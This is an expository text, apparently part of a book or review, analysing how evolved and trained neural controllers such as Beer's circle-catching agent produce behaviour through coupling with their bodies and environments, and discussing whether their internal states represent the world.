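Sixteen dimensions can't be plotted directly, so Beer tried various combinations of three. The clearest plot used x, y and the output of interneuron 9, one variable each from the body, the world and the network. In this plot, the 24 trials form two bundles of trajectories, one for objects that start on the left and one for those that start on the right. Each scan takes both bundles across the midline in opposite directions, so they wind around each other.

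For circles, the bundles cross three times. Where they would cross a fourth time, they merge and follow the midline down, and the agent catches the circle. As the object gets wider, the crossings happen earlier in the fall. At a width about halfway between the circle's and the diamond's, the bundles no longer merge, and the agent avoids the object. At a width of about 40, they merge at the third crossing, which accounts for the odd catches there. For a full-sized diamond, they cross twice and then separate.

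If this pattern continued, the bundles should also merge at the second crossing for some wider objects, and at the first crossing for even wider ones. The agent should therefore catch diamonds in two further ranges of width. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both ranges. Catches rose in a short range from about 47.7 to 54.5, fell again, and then rose slowly from about 59. The trajectories merged at the second crossing in the first range and at the first crossing in the second.

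This is good evidence that the winding pattern is not an artifact of the chosen plot. Someone who knew only that the agent catches narrow objects and avoids wide ones would have predicted that it avoids all of these diamonds. But the pattern does not explain why the bundles wind or sometimes merge. To explain that, Beer had to analyze the network separately from its environment.

### A map of velocities

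Suppose the object stays at one position (x, y) relative to the agent, whatever the agent does. The network's input is then constant, and its state settles at a stable fixed point (Beer found no cycles). The motor outputs at that fixed point determine the agent's horizontal velocity. Repeating this for every position gives a map of the velocities that the agent would settle to.

The map has centring zones, where the settled velocity would bring the object towards the midline, and avoidance zones, where it would take the object away. Stop zones, where the settled velocity is zero, lie on the midline. In a few places the network has more than one stable fixed point, so the settled velocity depends on the network's earlier state. The borders between zones are mostly straight lines, because the input changes abruptly when the object's edge moves onto or off a ray.

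This controller settles too slowly for such a frozen-input map to be exact, so the agent's velocity lags behind the velocity the map gives. Beer calls this lag neuronal inertia, and it produces the scanning.

In a simplified model with invented numbers, the object's velocity relative to the agent, v, follows the velocity on the map, V, with a lag: τ dv/dt = V − v. An object on the right moves left at 3 units per unit of time and crosses the midline. On the left side, the map's velocity is 3 to the right, but v takes time to change, so the object travels a further 0.92τ units left before it turns back. Halving the time constant τ halves this overshoot. When Beer shortened the time constants of the real agent's interneurons, its performance dropped sharply, so this agent relies on its lag to tell the shapes apart.

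Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, treats the explanation as a description of a mechanism with two parts. Fourteen equations describe the network, which turns the object's position into a velocity, and the other two describe the world, which turns that velocity into a new position. The agent scans by repeatedly overshooting and reversing. It reverses when the object stays long enough in a zone where the map's velocity points the other way.

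A falling circle passes through a series of centring zones. Each turns it back towards the midline, and it overshoots three times. On its fourth approach it enters a stop zone and stays there. A diamond starts in much the same way, but its avoidance zones are larger and reach higher, and they push it outwards after the first scan. At the second reversal, where a circle would meet only centring zones, the diamond touches the top of an avoidance zone, so the agent only pauses. A centring zone then briefly pulls the diamond back before the avoidance zone pushes it away permanently.

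### Why width decides

The main stop zone is the region where the object covers exactly the five middle rays. The outer two of these rays are 10 degrees from the vertical, so a centred object of width w covers all five once its height falls below

y = (w/2) / tan 10° ≈ 2.84 w

That is about 85 for a circle and 120 for a diamond. A wider object raises the stop zone and the surrounding avoidance zones, so the object reaches them earlier in the agent's scan.

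Beer used this to calculate where the extra ranges of catching should begin. For ordinary circles, the fourth crossing of the midline happens on average 13.6 units below the top of the stop zone. He assumed that each earlier crossing would also start producing catches at that same distance below the top. For example, a crossing at a height of 122 would start producing catches at a width of about 48.

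The predicted widths were fairly accurate for all three extra ranges. The range near 40 was already known, but the calculation's one adjustable number came from ordinary circles, not from any of the three ranges.

The map also explains why the first two extra ranges end. As the object widens, the avoidance zones beside the stop zone grow until they push the object away before it can enter the stop zone. The last range does not end this way, because a second stop zone lower down, where the object covers all seven rays, eventually becomes so large that the object always enters it.

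The maps also explain the results of the shape swaps. Replacing a circle with a diamond changes the map but not the object's position or the network's state. Whether the agent then catches the diamond depends on where the object is on the new map and how the network is already moving the agent, both of which change throughout a scan. Both maps also have avoidance zones at their outer edges, from which Beer correctly predicted that the agent would avoid even circles if they started far enough to the side.

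### Stopping on one trial and not on another

Some objects that enter the main stop zone stay in it, while others pass through. In the simplified model, V is zero in this zone, and an object that enters with velocity v travels a further vτ before it stops. With τ = 2, an object that enters at velocity 1 travels 2 more units, and one that enters at velocity 3 travels 6. If the zone extends 4 units ahead, the first object stops inside it and the second passes through, although the sensor readings may be the same in both cases.

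The real network's state includes more than a velocity. Beer compared four trials in which the object entered the stop zone while moving left in the agent's view. In all four, the network's state was moving toward a fixed point with zero velocity.

- A circle that the agent caught drifted back to the right a little, and then the network reached the fixed point.
- A circle that it wrongly avoided also turned back to the right, but so fast that it left the zone before the network had settled.
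- A diamond that it avoided crossed the zone so quickly that the network's state hardly changed.
- A diamond that it wrongly caught came to rest even more directly than the first circle.

Both mistakes began earlier in the trial, when a delayed scan brought the object into the zone while the network was in an unusual state. So the current input explains which state the network is moving toward, but whether it reaches that state in time depends on what happened earlier in the trial.

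This part of the account is qualitative. Beer did not work out which entering states lead to a catch, so predicting the outcome of a new borderline trial still requires simulating it.

### The neurons behind the map

Four of the five interneurons produce most of the map, and they work in mirror-image pairs. When the object is on the left, activity in interneuron 9 moves it right, towards the midline, and activity in interneuron 12 moves it further left. Interneurons 11 and 8 mirror these effects for objects on the right. Each of the four excites one motor neuron and inhibits the other.

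The stop zones exist because inhibition from the sensory neurons outweighs excitation when the object covers the five middle rays or all seven. The four interneurons then switch off, and the two motors balance. Some places have more than one fixed point because interneurons inhibit each other, so whichever is already active tends to keep the other off.

To check this, Beer calculated a separate velocity map for each of the four interneurons and added the maps. The sum closely matched the map for the whole network. It could not match exactly because a motor neuron's output levels off as its input grows, so two inputs together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

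The lag is harder to trace because every neuron contributes to it. During most of a trial, mutual inhibition keeps all but one of the four interneurons quiet. When a circle starts on the right, the interneurons become active in the order 11, 12, 9, 8, 11, 9, 12. The last two activations overlap, which ends the scanning.

In earlier scans from left to right, interneuron 9 stays active until the object reaches the right half of the view, where the sensory neurons on that side inhibit it. By then the object is moving fast enough to overshoot. In the final scan, interneuron 12 becomes active while the object is still approaching the midline. It inhibits interneuron 9 and drives the motors in the opposite direction, so the object slows and stops in the stop zone.

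### Cutting the connection from 12 to 9

If this account is right, interneuron 9 should stay active longer when interneuron 12 cannot inhibit it, and the circle should pass through the stop zone. Beer cut the connection from 12 to 9 just as the circle entered the zone on the final scan. The cut had to be temporary because the connection may also affect earlier scans, so a permanent cut could have changed the whole trial.

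Interneuron 9 then stayed active for about as long as it had in the earlier scans. The circle passed through the stop zone, and the agent avoided it with a movement very similar to the one it makes for diamonds, but one scan later than usual.

Beer had predicted both the change in interneuron 9 and the missed catch, which makes the test more convincing than a drop in the agent's score would have been. He did not report cutting a different connection at the same moment for comparison. A catch depends on fine timing, so other cuts might also cause a miss, but they would be less likely to do so by prolonging interneuron 9's activity. The account also does not explain why interneuron 12 becomes active early in the final scan but not in the previous ones.

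### The neuron that looked idle

The fifth interneuron, number 10, lies on the network's line of symmetry. It has a high threshold and inhibits itself, and the sensory neurons either inhibit it strongly or excite it very weakly. Beer expected from the wiring that it would stay off most of the time and matter little.

When Beer removed the neuron, the score for avoiding diamonds barely changed, from 99.38 to 99.18 per cent, but the score for catching circles fell from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent, more than doubling the shortfall from a perfect score. He attributes this drop to a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour, which he does not describe. He left the neuron out of the rest of the analysis.

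Interneuron 10's connections to the two motor neurons are equal, so it cannot push the agent to one side by itself. It inhibits the other interneurons, and two of them, 8 and 12, strongly excite it. Since interneuron 12 is active when the agent stops under a circle, interneuron 10 might help time the stop, but nobody has tested this. The account based on four interneurons therefore explains how the agent catches circles in general, but leaves out something that a noticeable share of catches depend on.

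### Other agents on the same task

Beer analysed one agent and listed extending the analysis to others as future work. He and his colleagues had already compared a large set of successful evolved walking circuits.

In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an MIT course paper written before Beer published his analysis, Fitzpatrick evolved several agents with the same body, task and network design as Beer's. All of them relied on width in some way, and Fitzpatrick correctly guessed that Beer's agent did too. The agent he examined most closely otherwise worked differently from Beer's. It responded to a change of shape only if the change came early enough, so it had something much more like a moment of decision.

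Fitzpatrick replaced the readings of one sensor at a time with those for the opposite shape, and found that only two of the seven sensors mattered much for telling the shapes apart. As the agent moved under a circle, these two sensors were active at separate times, with a gap in between. Under a diamond, the two periods overlapped. When he changed the length of the gap artificially, the agent's behaviour ranged from full attraction to full avoidance. He also briefly perturbed each interneuron at different times. Only two of the five were sensitive, and only during a limited period, when a perturbation could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle.

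This agent caught objects about 20 to 30 units wide and avoided all others in a test of widths up to 60. Unlike Beer's agent, it did not also catch objects near 40 or 50 units wide. Catching objects at those widths confirms Beer's explanation of his own agent, but it is not a general consequence of the task or the network design.

In later versions of the task, the agent has to tell circles from horizontal lines of the same width, so width alone is of little use. Vasu and Izquierdo (2017), in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, used networks of neurons that communicate in brief pulses, and ran 100 evolutionary searches for each of six network sizes. One interneuron was never enough, but networks with two evolved as reliably as larger ones. In their best three-interneuron network, one interneuron was silent when the agent avoided lines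 and became active only when the agent made its final adjustments under a circle. *Multifunctionality in embodied agents* (2018) adds a second task, balancing a pole that the agent senses through the same rays.

The lag may not be necessary either. Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, re-analysed Beer's kind of task and found that agents with no internal state can perform well. *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity* reports that, in a related task, agents without memory can cope even when identical sensor readings require different responses. Beer's agent does depend on its lag, as the experiment with shorter time constants showed, but another agent could solve the problem by moving to make the readings easier to tell apart.

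Fitzpatrick also points out that the simulation has no noise. A little noise would help the agent avoid a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because it would break the symmetry that keeps the agent still. It could also disrupt catches that depend on interneuron 9 switching off at the right moment. Beer did not test how much of the behaviour would persist with noise.

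## When the controller and its environment act as one system

The circle-catching agent scans only because its slow network and the object's changing position keep affecting each other. In other agents, the environment can even supply a memory or rhythm that a researcher would normally look for inside the controller.

### Coupling and the joint state

Two systems are coupled when the state of each affects how the other changes, as with a thermostat and a room. A thermometer is not coupled to the weather, because it has no effect on the weather. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, models an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are, in general, jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. The connections can be physical forces, as between a foot and the ground, or signals that reach the agent's sensors. *The dynamics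 of perception and action* treats these as mechanical and informational coupling, respectively.

Let s be the state of the body and the environment. Li and colleagues describe an acting agent with two update rules:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(s(t))),  s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

Here o(s) is the observation the agent receives in state s, T is the rule by which the world changes, and a(t) is the action, which depends on h. Each rule uses a value that the other produces. The pair (s, h) is the joint state, and if nothing is random, it determines everything that follows. The hidden state h alone does not, because an agent can have the same h in two places and receive different observations.

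The joint state can have fixed points, attractors and transients, just as h can, but they need not match the controller's. A single-unit example is enough to show this.

### A memory outside the unit

The memory unit in the first section stores a bit because its self-weight is 8. Give it a self-weight of 3 instead and keep the bias of −4:

τ dy/dt = −y + 3σ(y − 4) + I

This unit's self-weight is below 4, so it has only one resting value for any constant input and cannot store a bit. With no input, that value is near 0.06.

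Now suppose the unit's output controls a lamp, and the lamp shines on the unit's light sensor. If the world instantly returns an input of I = 5σ(y − 4), the equation becomes

τ dy/dt = −y + 3σ(y − 4) + 5σ(y − 4) = −y + 8σ(y − 4)

This is the same equation as for the isolated memory unit, so y again settles near 0.17 if it starts below 4 and near 7.83 if it starts above. The controller has no memory of its own, but the loop through the lamp gives the agent a one-bit memory.

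A researcher cannot distinguish this agent from one with a self-weight of 8 and no lamp by recording y, however long the recording. A probe would find the bit in both. Overwriting y would not help either, because both agents follow the same equation from any starting value. The researcher has to look at the weights or the input to tell them apart. When y is high, the input is about 4.9 in the agent with the lamp and zero in the other.

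The environment can also remove a unit's ability to store a bit. If it feeds −5σ(y − 4) back to the unit with a self-weight of 8, this feedback and the unit's self-excitation add up to 3σ(y − 4), and the only resting value is again near 0.06. A high y in the acting agent brings back an input of about −4.9, far below the −1.07 at which the high resting value disappears. A frozen-input analysis with I = 0 would miss this effect, because it would find the two stable points that let the unit store a bit in isolation.

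### Replaying, cutting and pushing

The replay test described earlier, which feeds the controller the observations from a normal run regardless of its actions, can also show what maintains a memory. The replay must start from a different hidden state, because the original one would only reproduce the original run. When the agent with the lamp stores a 1, the recorded input is a constant 4.9. That input drives the unit to 7.83 even from a start of 0.17, so the recording determines the result and the starting bit is lost. For the isolated memory unit, the recorded input is zero and the two starting values stay different. If hidden states stay different under identical observations, the controller itself holds a memory.

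A second test cuts the loop by holding the input constant. The unit with a self-weight of 3 falls to 0.06 when the input is fixed at zero and rises to 7.83 when the input is fixed at 4.9. In both cases, its final value no longer depends on its starting value.

A researcher can also open the loop on the motor side. *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) does this by deleting the equation that ties the motor command to the agent's internal state, then treating the command as a free variable and examining how the sensors respond to it. In the lamp example, this would give the curve 5σ(y − 4), which is the environment's half of the loop.

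Buhrmann and colleagues stress that nobody can deduce the closed-loop behaviour from this half alone. In one experiment they cite, people wear a single on–off light sensor on the hand and feel a vibration when it detects light. They can judge the distance to a lamp only by moving the arm while keeping the sensor pointed at the lamp. The elbow and shoulder angles then change together in a fixed relation, which appears only while the person is using the vibration to guide the arm.

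When the environment takes time to respond, it helps to perturb the controller and the environment separately. Suppose the lamp's brightness e follows τₗ de/dt = −e + 5σ(y − 4), with a time constant τₗ ten times that of the unit, and the agent is storing a 1. If a researcher overwrites y with 0.17, the lamp is still bright, so y climbs back past 4 after about 1.3 of its time constants and the bit survives. If the researcher instead switches the lamp off briefly, y falls below 4 before the lamp recovers, and the bit is lost. With a lamp ten times faster than the unit, the results are reversed. In both cases, the bit survives a disturbance to the faster side of the loop because the slower side holds it in the meantime, although neither side could keep it without the other.

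### Does internal state explain behaviour at all?

These examples support a general argument against explaining behaviour from internal state:

1. An account explains an agent's behaviour only if it predicts what the agent will do.
2. The agent's actions depend on its hidden state and its observations.
3. The observations depend on the environment, including what earlier actions have done to it.
4. The same controller, starting from the same hidden state, can therefore behave differently in different environments.
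5. An account of the internal state alone therefore cannot predict the behaviour, and so does not explain it.

The unit with a self-weight of 3 proves the fourth step, since it stores a bit with the lamp and none without it. Izquierdo and Bührmann (2008), in *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network Evolved for Two Qualitatively Different Tasks*, studied a larger case, a single network evolved both to walk and to follow a chemical gradient. One could not tell from that network's weights alone which task it is doing. Beer, in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, concludes that the proper unit of analysis is the entire brain-body-environment system.

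The argument is valid, but it rules out less than it seems to, because an explanation can include assumptions about the environment. "In a world that returns 5σ(y − 4), a unit with a self-weight of 3 stores one bit" is an explanation that states its condition and predicts what will happen if someone removes the lamp. Similarly, an explanation of a pendulum clock assumes gravity, and the account of the Sokoban network assumes that boxes move when the agent pushes them. Beer's account of the circle-catching agent includes two equations for the body and the falling object.

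Such an explanation requires that someone can state the environment's rule. This is easy for a lamp or a board game, but much harder for a robot on terrain that nobody has described, or when the environment contains another agent whose behaviour needs explaining just as much.

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that the mind extends into the world. Critics accuse them of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a mind because it is coupled to that mind. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth, 2013) replies that the inference is a fallacy only when the coupling is linear. On this view, nonlinear coupling produces a whole that cannot be divided into the contributions of its parts.

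The lamp is a counterexample to that view. Its coupling is nonlinear, yet the total weight of 8 is the sum of 3 from the unit and 5 from the world. Linear coupling can also produce behaviour that neither part has, as in Ger and Barak's sliding mass example below. Whether to call the lamp part of the agent's memory is therefore largely a choice of words, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

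### One neuron that oscillates

Froese and colleagues backed their argument with an experiment on two simulated robots. Each robot is a disc with two motors and two sound sensors that gives off a constant sound. The researchers evolved networks of three CTRNN neurons to bring the robots together, then removed one neuron at a time and evolved the rest further. To their surprise, a single neuron per robot was enough. The robots spiral towards each other and collide repeatedly.

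A single CTRNN neuron with constant input cannot oscillate, because it would have to rise and fall through the same value, and its equation allows only one direction of change at each value. When Froese and colleagues ran a robot's neuron alone, it settled to a fixed point. When the two robots interacted, both neurons kept oscillating and never quite repeated themselves. The largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which small differences grow, was −0.414 for the isolated neuron and +0.091 for the coupled one, and a positive value is a sign of chaos.

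The robots' sounds are constant, so the volume at each sensor varies only because the robots move and turn. This rules out an oscillating signal from outside, which would also have made the neuron oscillate. When the researchers let the robots pass through each other, nothing changed until about time 175, when the robots would first have collided. The robots then came to rest exactly on top of each other, and both neurons settled. This test is the best evidence in the study because it changed the environment without changing the controllers.

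The claim about chaos is weaker because it comes from one run of one evolved pair. Also, the theorem that rules out chaos in fewer than three dimensions applies to smooth systems, whereas a collision changes the robots' velocities abruptly. The oscillation itself is unsurprising, since the joint state has eight variables (a neuron, two coordinates and a heading for each robot), more than enough for a system to oscillate.

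A child on a swing provides an even clearer case, with one controller and no partner. Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, analysed an earlier model in which the child pumps the swing by stretching and contracting. The controller is a single variable u:

du/dt = 20(A tanh(2v) − u)

Here v is the speed at which the body is stretching, and A is the strength of the sensory signal. If v stays constant, u settles at A tanh(2v) for any value of A. A frozen-input analysis would therefore always yield one stable point. The joint system, however, has five variables and behaves in three ways as A increases. When A is small, the swing comes to rest. Past a first threshold it swings steadily, and after a further series of changes its motion becomes chaotic and it loops over the top.

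Pak and colleagues then spread the controller and the body along a line, so that signals had to diffuse from one point to the next. The faster the signals diffused, the larger A had to be for the swing to start. The threshold thus depends on the physical layout as well as the strength of the signal, and someone who examined only the equation for u would not know a threshold existed.

### Interactions that neither agent sustains alone

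Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo, in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, studied pairs of agents that have to find each other on a ring. Each agent's single sensor responds the same way to its partner, a fixed object, and a "shadow" that moves along with the partner at a distance. Only the partner can sense the agent in return. Of 300 evolutionary searches for circuits of two to four neurons, 26 produced circuits that passed a test with 36,000 starting positions. In 18 of these, the partners cross a few times and then stay close together. In the other eight, they keep crossing back and forth indefinitely.

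The researchers analysed one of the eight in detail. When its sensor detects something, the agent slows down and turns back. It crosses the fixed object three times before moving on, and it leaves the shadow sooner because the shadow moves away. With the partner, each agent's turn triggers a turn by the other, so they keep crossing.

With its input frozen, this three-neuron circuit has one stable point when the sensor is fully off and two when it is fully on. In between, from a sensor value of 0.12 to somewhat above 0.5, it has a stable limit cycle. Merritt and colleagues followed the circuit's state during real encounters and found that it moved back and forth between the points for "off" and "on" as the agents passed each other and the sensor switched on and off. The limit cycle played no important part in the perpetual crossing, although the frozen-input analysis alone suggests that it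 drives the behaviour.

Half of the eight perpetual crossers had no limit cycle, so the behaviour does not need one. Four of the other 18 circuits had one. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with so few circuits the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Merritt and colleagues tested whether the agent needs a partner that responds by replacing the partner with a decoy that moved back and forth at a fixed frequency and amplitude. The decoy fooled the agent at many combinations of frequency and amplitude, so the agent does not really detect whether the other party is reacting to it. Oddly, a decoy with about the same frequency and amplitude as the real partner did not hold the agent's attention well. The real partner must contribute something more, perhaps the timing of its turns. Replaying the partner's recorded movements exactly would be a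 stricter test.

All these partners were clones, so Merritt and colleagues also paired circuits from different searches. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.78 for three-neuron circuits and 0.84 for four-neuron ones. Some pairs scored perfectly and others no better than chance. Neither the limit cycles of the individual circuits nor their crossing strategies predicted which pairs would succeed. One pair scored 1, but only 0.67 after the two circuits swapped sides of the ring. Since the circuits themselves were unchanged, the difference came from how they interacted.

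A pair of agents can use information that neither could sense alone. In *Imitation by social interaction?* (Froese, Lenay and Ikegami, 2012), each agent has a sensor some distance from its body, and cannot sense that distance in itself or in its partner. If the two agents' distances differ, each has to keep moving in the same direction to find the other again, so the pair drifts sideways. The drift shows which way to correct the mismatch. In an earlier experiment with the same set-up, people used the drift to match their distances. Simulated agents with very small networks also ended up with matching distances. Searching inside one agent for a measurement of its partner's body would therefore not explain the behaviour, because neither agent has such a measurement.

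### A body that remembers

In *Backpropagation through Soft Body* (Tomioka, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), the controller is a feed-forward network, which has no memory, and the body is a simulated web of masses and springs. The researchers trained the network's weights together with the springs' stiffness, damping and length by propagating errors back through the simulated physics.

In one task, the system received a stream of random numbers, and the height of the central mass had to follow a target calculated from past inputs and outputs. The trained system did this fairly well. The network could only turn the current number into forces on the masses, so any information the system kept about earlier numbers had to be in the masses' positions and velocities.

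In another task, the network turned an image of a handwritten digit into starting positions for the masses, and the central mass had to draw the digit once they were released. Different digits, especially 5, 7 and 8, were easier to tell apart in the body's movements than in the network's output, so the body did part of the recognition, which a designer would probably have left to the network.

In both tasks, the influence ran only from brain to body. Tomioka and colleagues added feedback from the body in a third experiment, with a caterpillar-like robot. They first trained the robot to move while a set of sine waves drove its springs. Then they replaced the sine waves with a simple layer fitted to calculate the drive signals from the current lengths of the springs. This layer has no memory or clock, so the robot can keep its rhythm only through the movement of its body. Of 20 robots, eight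 kept at least 70 per cent of their speed.

When the researchers then displaced the masses, the robots recovered about as often with the new layer as with the sine waves, although some slowed down and stopped. In a similar experiment where a mass had to trace a curve, some systems settled into a curve they had not been trained to trace. The joint system had more than one attractor, and the displacement determined which one it reached.

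### Learning inside the loop

Ger and Barak used their sliding mass to work out how training itself depends on the loop. They simplified the network to a linear one and put the mass's position and velocity and all the hidden values into a single vector. One matrix then moves this vector forward by a step:

P = [A, Bzᵀ ; mCA, W]

The semicolon separates two rows of blocks. A describes how the mass moves by itself, and W contains the network's recurrent weights. The other two blocks connect the mass and the network. Bzᵀ turns the hidden state into a push, and mCA feeds the new position back into the network. The system is stable if every eigenvalue of P has a magnitude below 1.

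Early in training, W has almost no effect, and the eigenvalues that matter are 1 ± √σ, where σ is the overlap between the network's input and output weights. This σ is the −k of the first section. With k = 0.25, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.5i, and their magnitude, 1.118, matches the 12 per cent growth calculated there. Every part of the system is linear, but the growing oscillation arises only when the network and the mass are coupled. Alone, the network would lose its state within a step, and the mass would coast at constant speed.

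The same calculation shows why the controller has to infer velocity. If the push is u = −k₁x − k₂v and the mass swings back and forth, the eigenvalues have magnitude √(1 + k₁ − k₂), so the swings shrink only if k₂, the weight on velocity, is larger than k₁. With k₁ = 0.25 and k₂ = 0.5, they shrink by 13 per cent per step.

Ger and Barak estimated k₁ and k₂ for their full, nonlinear networks by fitting this rule to the pushes the networks produced during training. The closed-loop and open-loop networks started and finished with similar values of k₁ and k₂, but passed through different values in between. The closed-loop network's long period without improvement ended just as its values entered the stable region.

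In the theory, that period results from a conflict. Pushing harder against the position improves control over the first few steps but makes later swings larger. The researchers tested this by training copies of one network on episodes of different lengths. Short episodes moved the largest eigenvalue away from stability, and long ones moved it towards stability. An open-loop network receives no penalty for the later swings, so its output weights can grow too early. This would account for the breakdown described in the first section. Over all of training, the open-loop network's copying error fell about tenfold, while its error on the real task fell about ten-thousandfold.

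Someone who had only snapshots of W would therefore misjudge what the network could do at each stage. W was more informative in a second task, where a network had to make a cursor follow a target that moved at several frequencies at once. The eigenvalues of W changed visibly as the network mastered each new frequency. The detailed theory covers only linear networks with very simple recurrent weights. Ger and Barak also trained their networks with exact gradients through a known environment, which are rarely available in reinforcement learning.

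### Loops that repeat with every episode

Li and colleagues looked for structure in the joint state of much larger agents. Some moved through ten-by-ten mazes and saw only the three-by-three area around them, while others played arcade games. The networks were vanilla RNNs, GRUs and Mamba, trained by evolution or reinforcement learning. During an episode, the joint state follows the ordinary update rules. When the agent reaches its goal, the episode ends and s jumps back to the start of the same maze or level, while the hidden state h carries over.

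After a few episodes, the agents settled on a route and repeated it. Their hidden states then followed the same closed loop in every episode, although nothing reset them. Li and colleagues interpret these loops as limit cycles of the joint system formed by the controller and its environment.

To test stability, they ran two copies of an agent with a tiny difference between them and measured how the distance δ between their joint states changed over K = 1,000 steps. The average growth rate is roughly

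λ = (1/K) ln(δ(t+K) / δ(t))

A λ of −0.01, for example, would shrink the difference to 37 per cent of its initial size in 100 steps. λ was consistently negative for trained networks and positive for random ones.

This measure may be less informative about the loop than it appears. The agents choose among a few discrete actions, and a tiny change in h will rarely change which one is most likely. If both copies choose the same actions, they also receive the same observations, and λ then measures how the network behaves under replayed input. Larger disturbances are more informative. When Li and colleagues disturbed either the agent's position or its hidden state, the hidden state usually returned to its loop quickly. It took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving opponents or prey, where observations repeat less because they depend heavily on things the agent does not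 control.

### How much the repetition explains

Repeated episodes alone can produce such loops. Li and colleagues prove that the hidden state converges to a single repeating cycle if the observations repeat every T steps and each update multiplies the difference between any two hidden states by at most c, where c is less than 1. Over one period, the difference shrinks to at most c^T of its original size. With c = 0.9 and episodes of 20 steps, at most 12 per cent remains after one episode and 1.5 per cent after two. The proof does not require the network to be trained or to perform the task well, so a closed loop in a plot of the hidden state is weak evidence that the agent has learned anything.

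Li and colleagues argue that the cycles do more than reflect the episodes, because an acting agent has to produce the actions that keep its observations repeating. They recorded the observations from one cycle of a trained GRU and replayed them in a loop to 100,000 copies of the network with random hidden states. After 1,000 steps, they kept the copies whose hidden state returned to the same value after each period and compared their actions with the recorded ones. Most of these stable cycles produced the wrong actions. The researchers call them "ghost orbits", because an agent following one would soon leave its route and change its observations. Only a few tight clusters of cycles produced the right action at every step.

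In an environment without randomness, a cycle that passes this test will sustain itself, so the test separates cycles that could exist in the acting agent from ones that exist only under replay. The finding that random networks had no valid cycles is less impressive, because the recording came from the trained network's own behaviour, so that network was bound to have at least one matching cycle. A fair comparison would give each random network a recording of its own repetitive behaviour, such as walking into the same wall.

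The ghost orbits also show that the trained network has a memory of its own, though Li and colleagues do not emphasise this. All the copies received the same observations but ended up in many different cycles, so by the replay test, the repeated observations do not overwrite that memory. The condition in the proof can therefore hold only within separate regions of the hidden state, each with its own cycle.

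The network's cycle corresponds closely to the agent's route. Li and colleagues represented each route as a grid of numbers that are highest along the path and fade with distance from it, so that similar routes have similar grids. They represented each cycle by its centre in the hidden state. They then compared the distances between routes with the distances between cycles, using thousands of examples that had passed the action test. The correlation was 0.95 for Mamba in the mazes. In the game Jumper, it was 0.85 for Mamba and 0.75 for the GRU. Some correlation is expected because similar routes give similar observations, which would drive even an untrained network through similar states, and the study does not include an untrained network for comparison.

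The injection experiment described earlier is better evidence that the agent uses its position among the cycles. Copying in the hidden state of an agent that had already settled cut the time to reach a good route from about 250 steps to about 50. The researchers copied only h and left the body at the start of the maze, so the right hidden state was enough to bring the joint state close to its cycle. But the hidden state came from an agent that had settled in the same maze. In a maze with different walls, it should lose its advantage or even slow the agent down. Li and colleagues do not report that test, which would show how much of the 200-step reduction depends on the match between hidden state and maze.

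## Whether the internal state represents the world

Researchers often say that a hidden state "represents" a cue, a map or a plan. They use the word for claims of very different strength, so two people can agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it represents anything.

### Three senses of the word

In the weakest sense, a state represents something if it carries information about it, so that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the thing. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and a thermometer, which carries information about temperature. Probes test for this kind of representation, and the measure R from an earlier section is a stricter version that excludes whatever the sensors currently show. The weak sense is easy to satisfy, since even a unit that the readout ignores can carry information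 about the cue in a T-maze.

A state stands in for something if it carries information about that thing while the agent cannot sense it, and guides the agent's behaviour in that thing's place. The T-maze agent cannot see the cue when it reaches the junction, so the unit that makes it turn stands in for the cue.

In the strongest sense of representation, the agent uses the stand-in as an indication of how things are, and the indication can be wrong. Suppose noise flips the stored cue halfway down the corridor, and the agent turns right when it should have turned left. Calling this a false memory rather than just a wrong turn assumes that the unit was supposed to track something. *Situated Neural Representations* defines that standard through correct functioning, which means that the system has learned to use the state to track a target, predict how the target will change and guide behaviour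 towards it. On this account, the flipped bit is an error because training shaped the unit to track the cue.

The philosopher Fred Dretske used "carrying information" in a strict sense that excludes error, so smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. The statistical information that probes measure allows for error. If noise flips a unit's stored bit in 10 per cent of runs, the unit still carries about 0.53 bits of information about a cue with two equally likely values.

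Philosophers disagree about whether a definition of representation should require the possibility of error. Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for language models: the activations carry the information, the system uses it for its task, and the system can misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third. Harding wanted representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but success and failure also depend on other things. An agent with the right cue in memory still fails if a motor jams.

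On some theories, what a state means depends on what evolution or learning selected it for. *Predictive processing and the representation wars* points out that such a theory can determine when a representation is wrong only after something else has established that the state is a representation. It therefore makes sense to find out whether an agent uses a state as a stand-in before asking about error.

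### Beer's argument

Beer used his circle-catching agent to question whether the stronger senses of "represent" apply to networks like the agent's. He takes the word literally to mean "present again", as a sketch does for someone who did not see the scene.

1. Cognitive scientists introduced internal representations largely to explain behaviour that goes beyond the present stimulus.
2. Internal state is enough to produce such behaviour.
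3. Physical systems in general have internal state, and few people would call all of it representation.
4. Different stimuli can put an agent into the same internal state, so a state need not correspond to one external event.
5. A representation must therefore be something more, namely an internal state with an intelligible meaning that also does causal work.
6. In the circle-catching agent, the analysis found no neuron or combination of neurons that stands for the object's width or for the decision to catch it.
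7. It is therefore better to describe the agent's internal state by how it shapes behaviour than by what it represents.

The one-unit memory from the first section is enough to prove that behaviour can depend on internal state as well as the current stimulus. Under the same input of 0.5, its motor is almost off or almost fully on, depending on what happened earlier. But such a unit can also stand in for a past event. Beer establishes that flexible behaviour alone is no evidence that internal state stands in for something.

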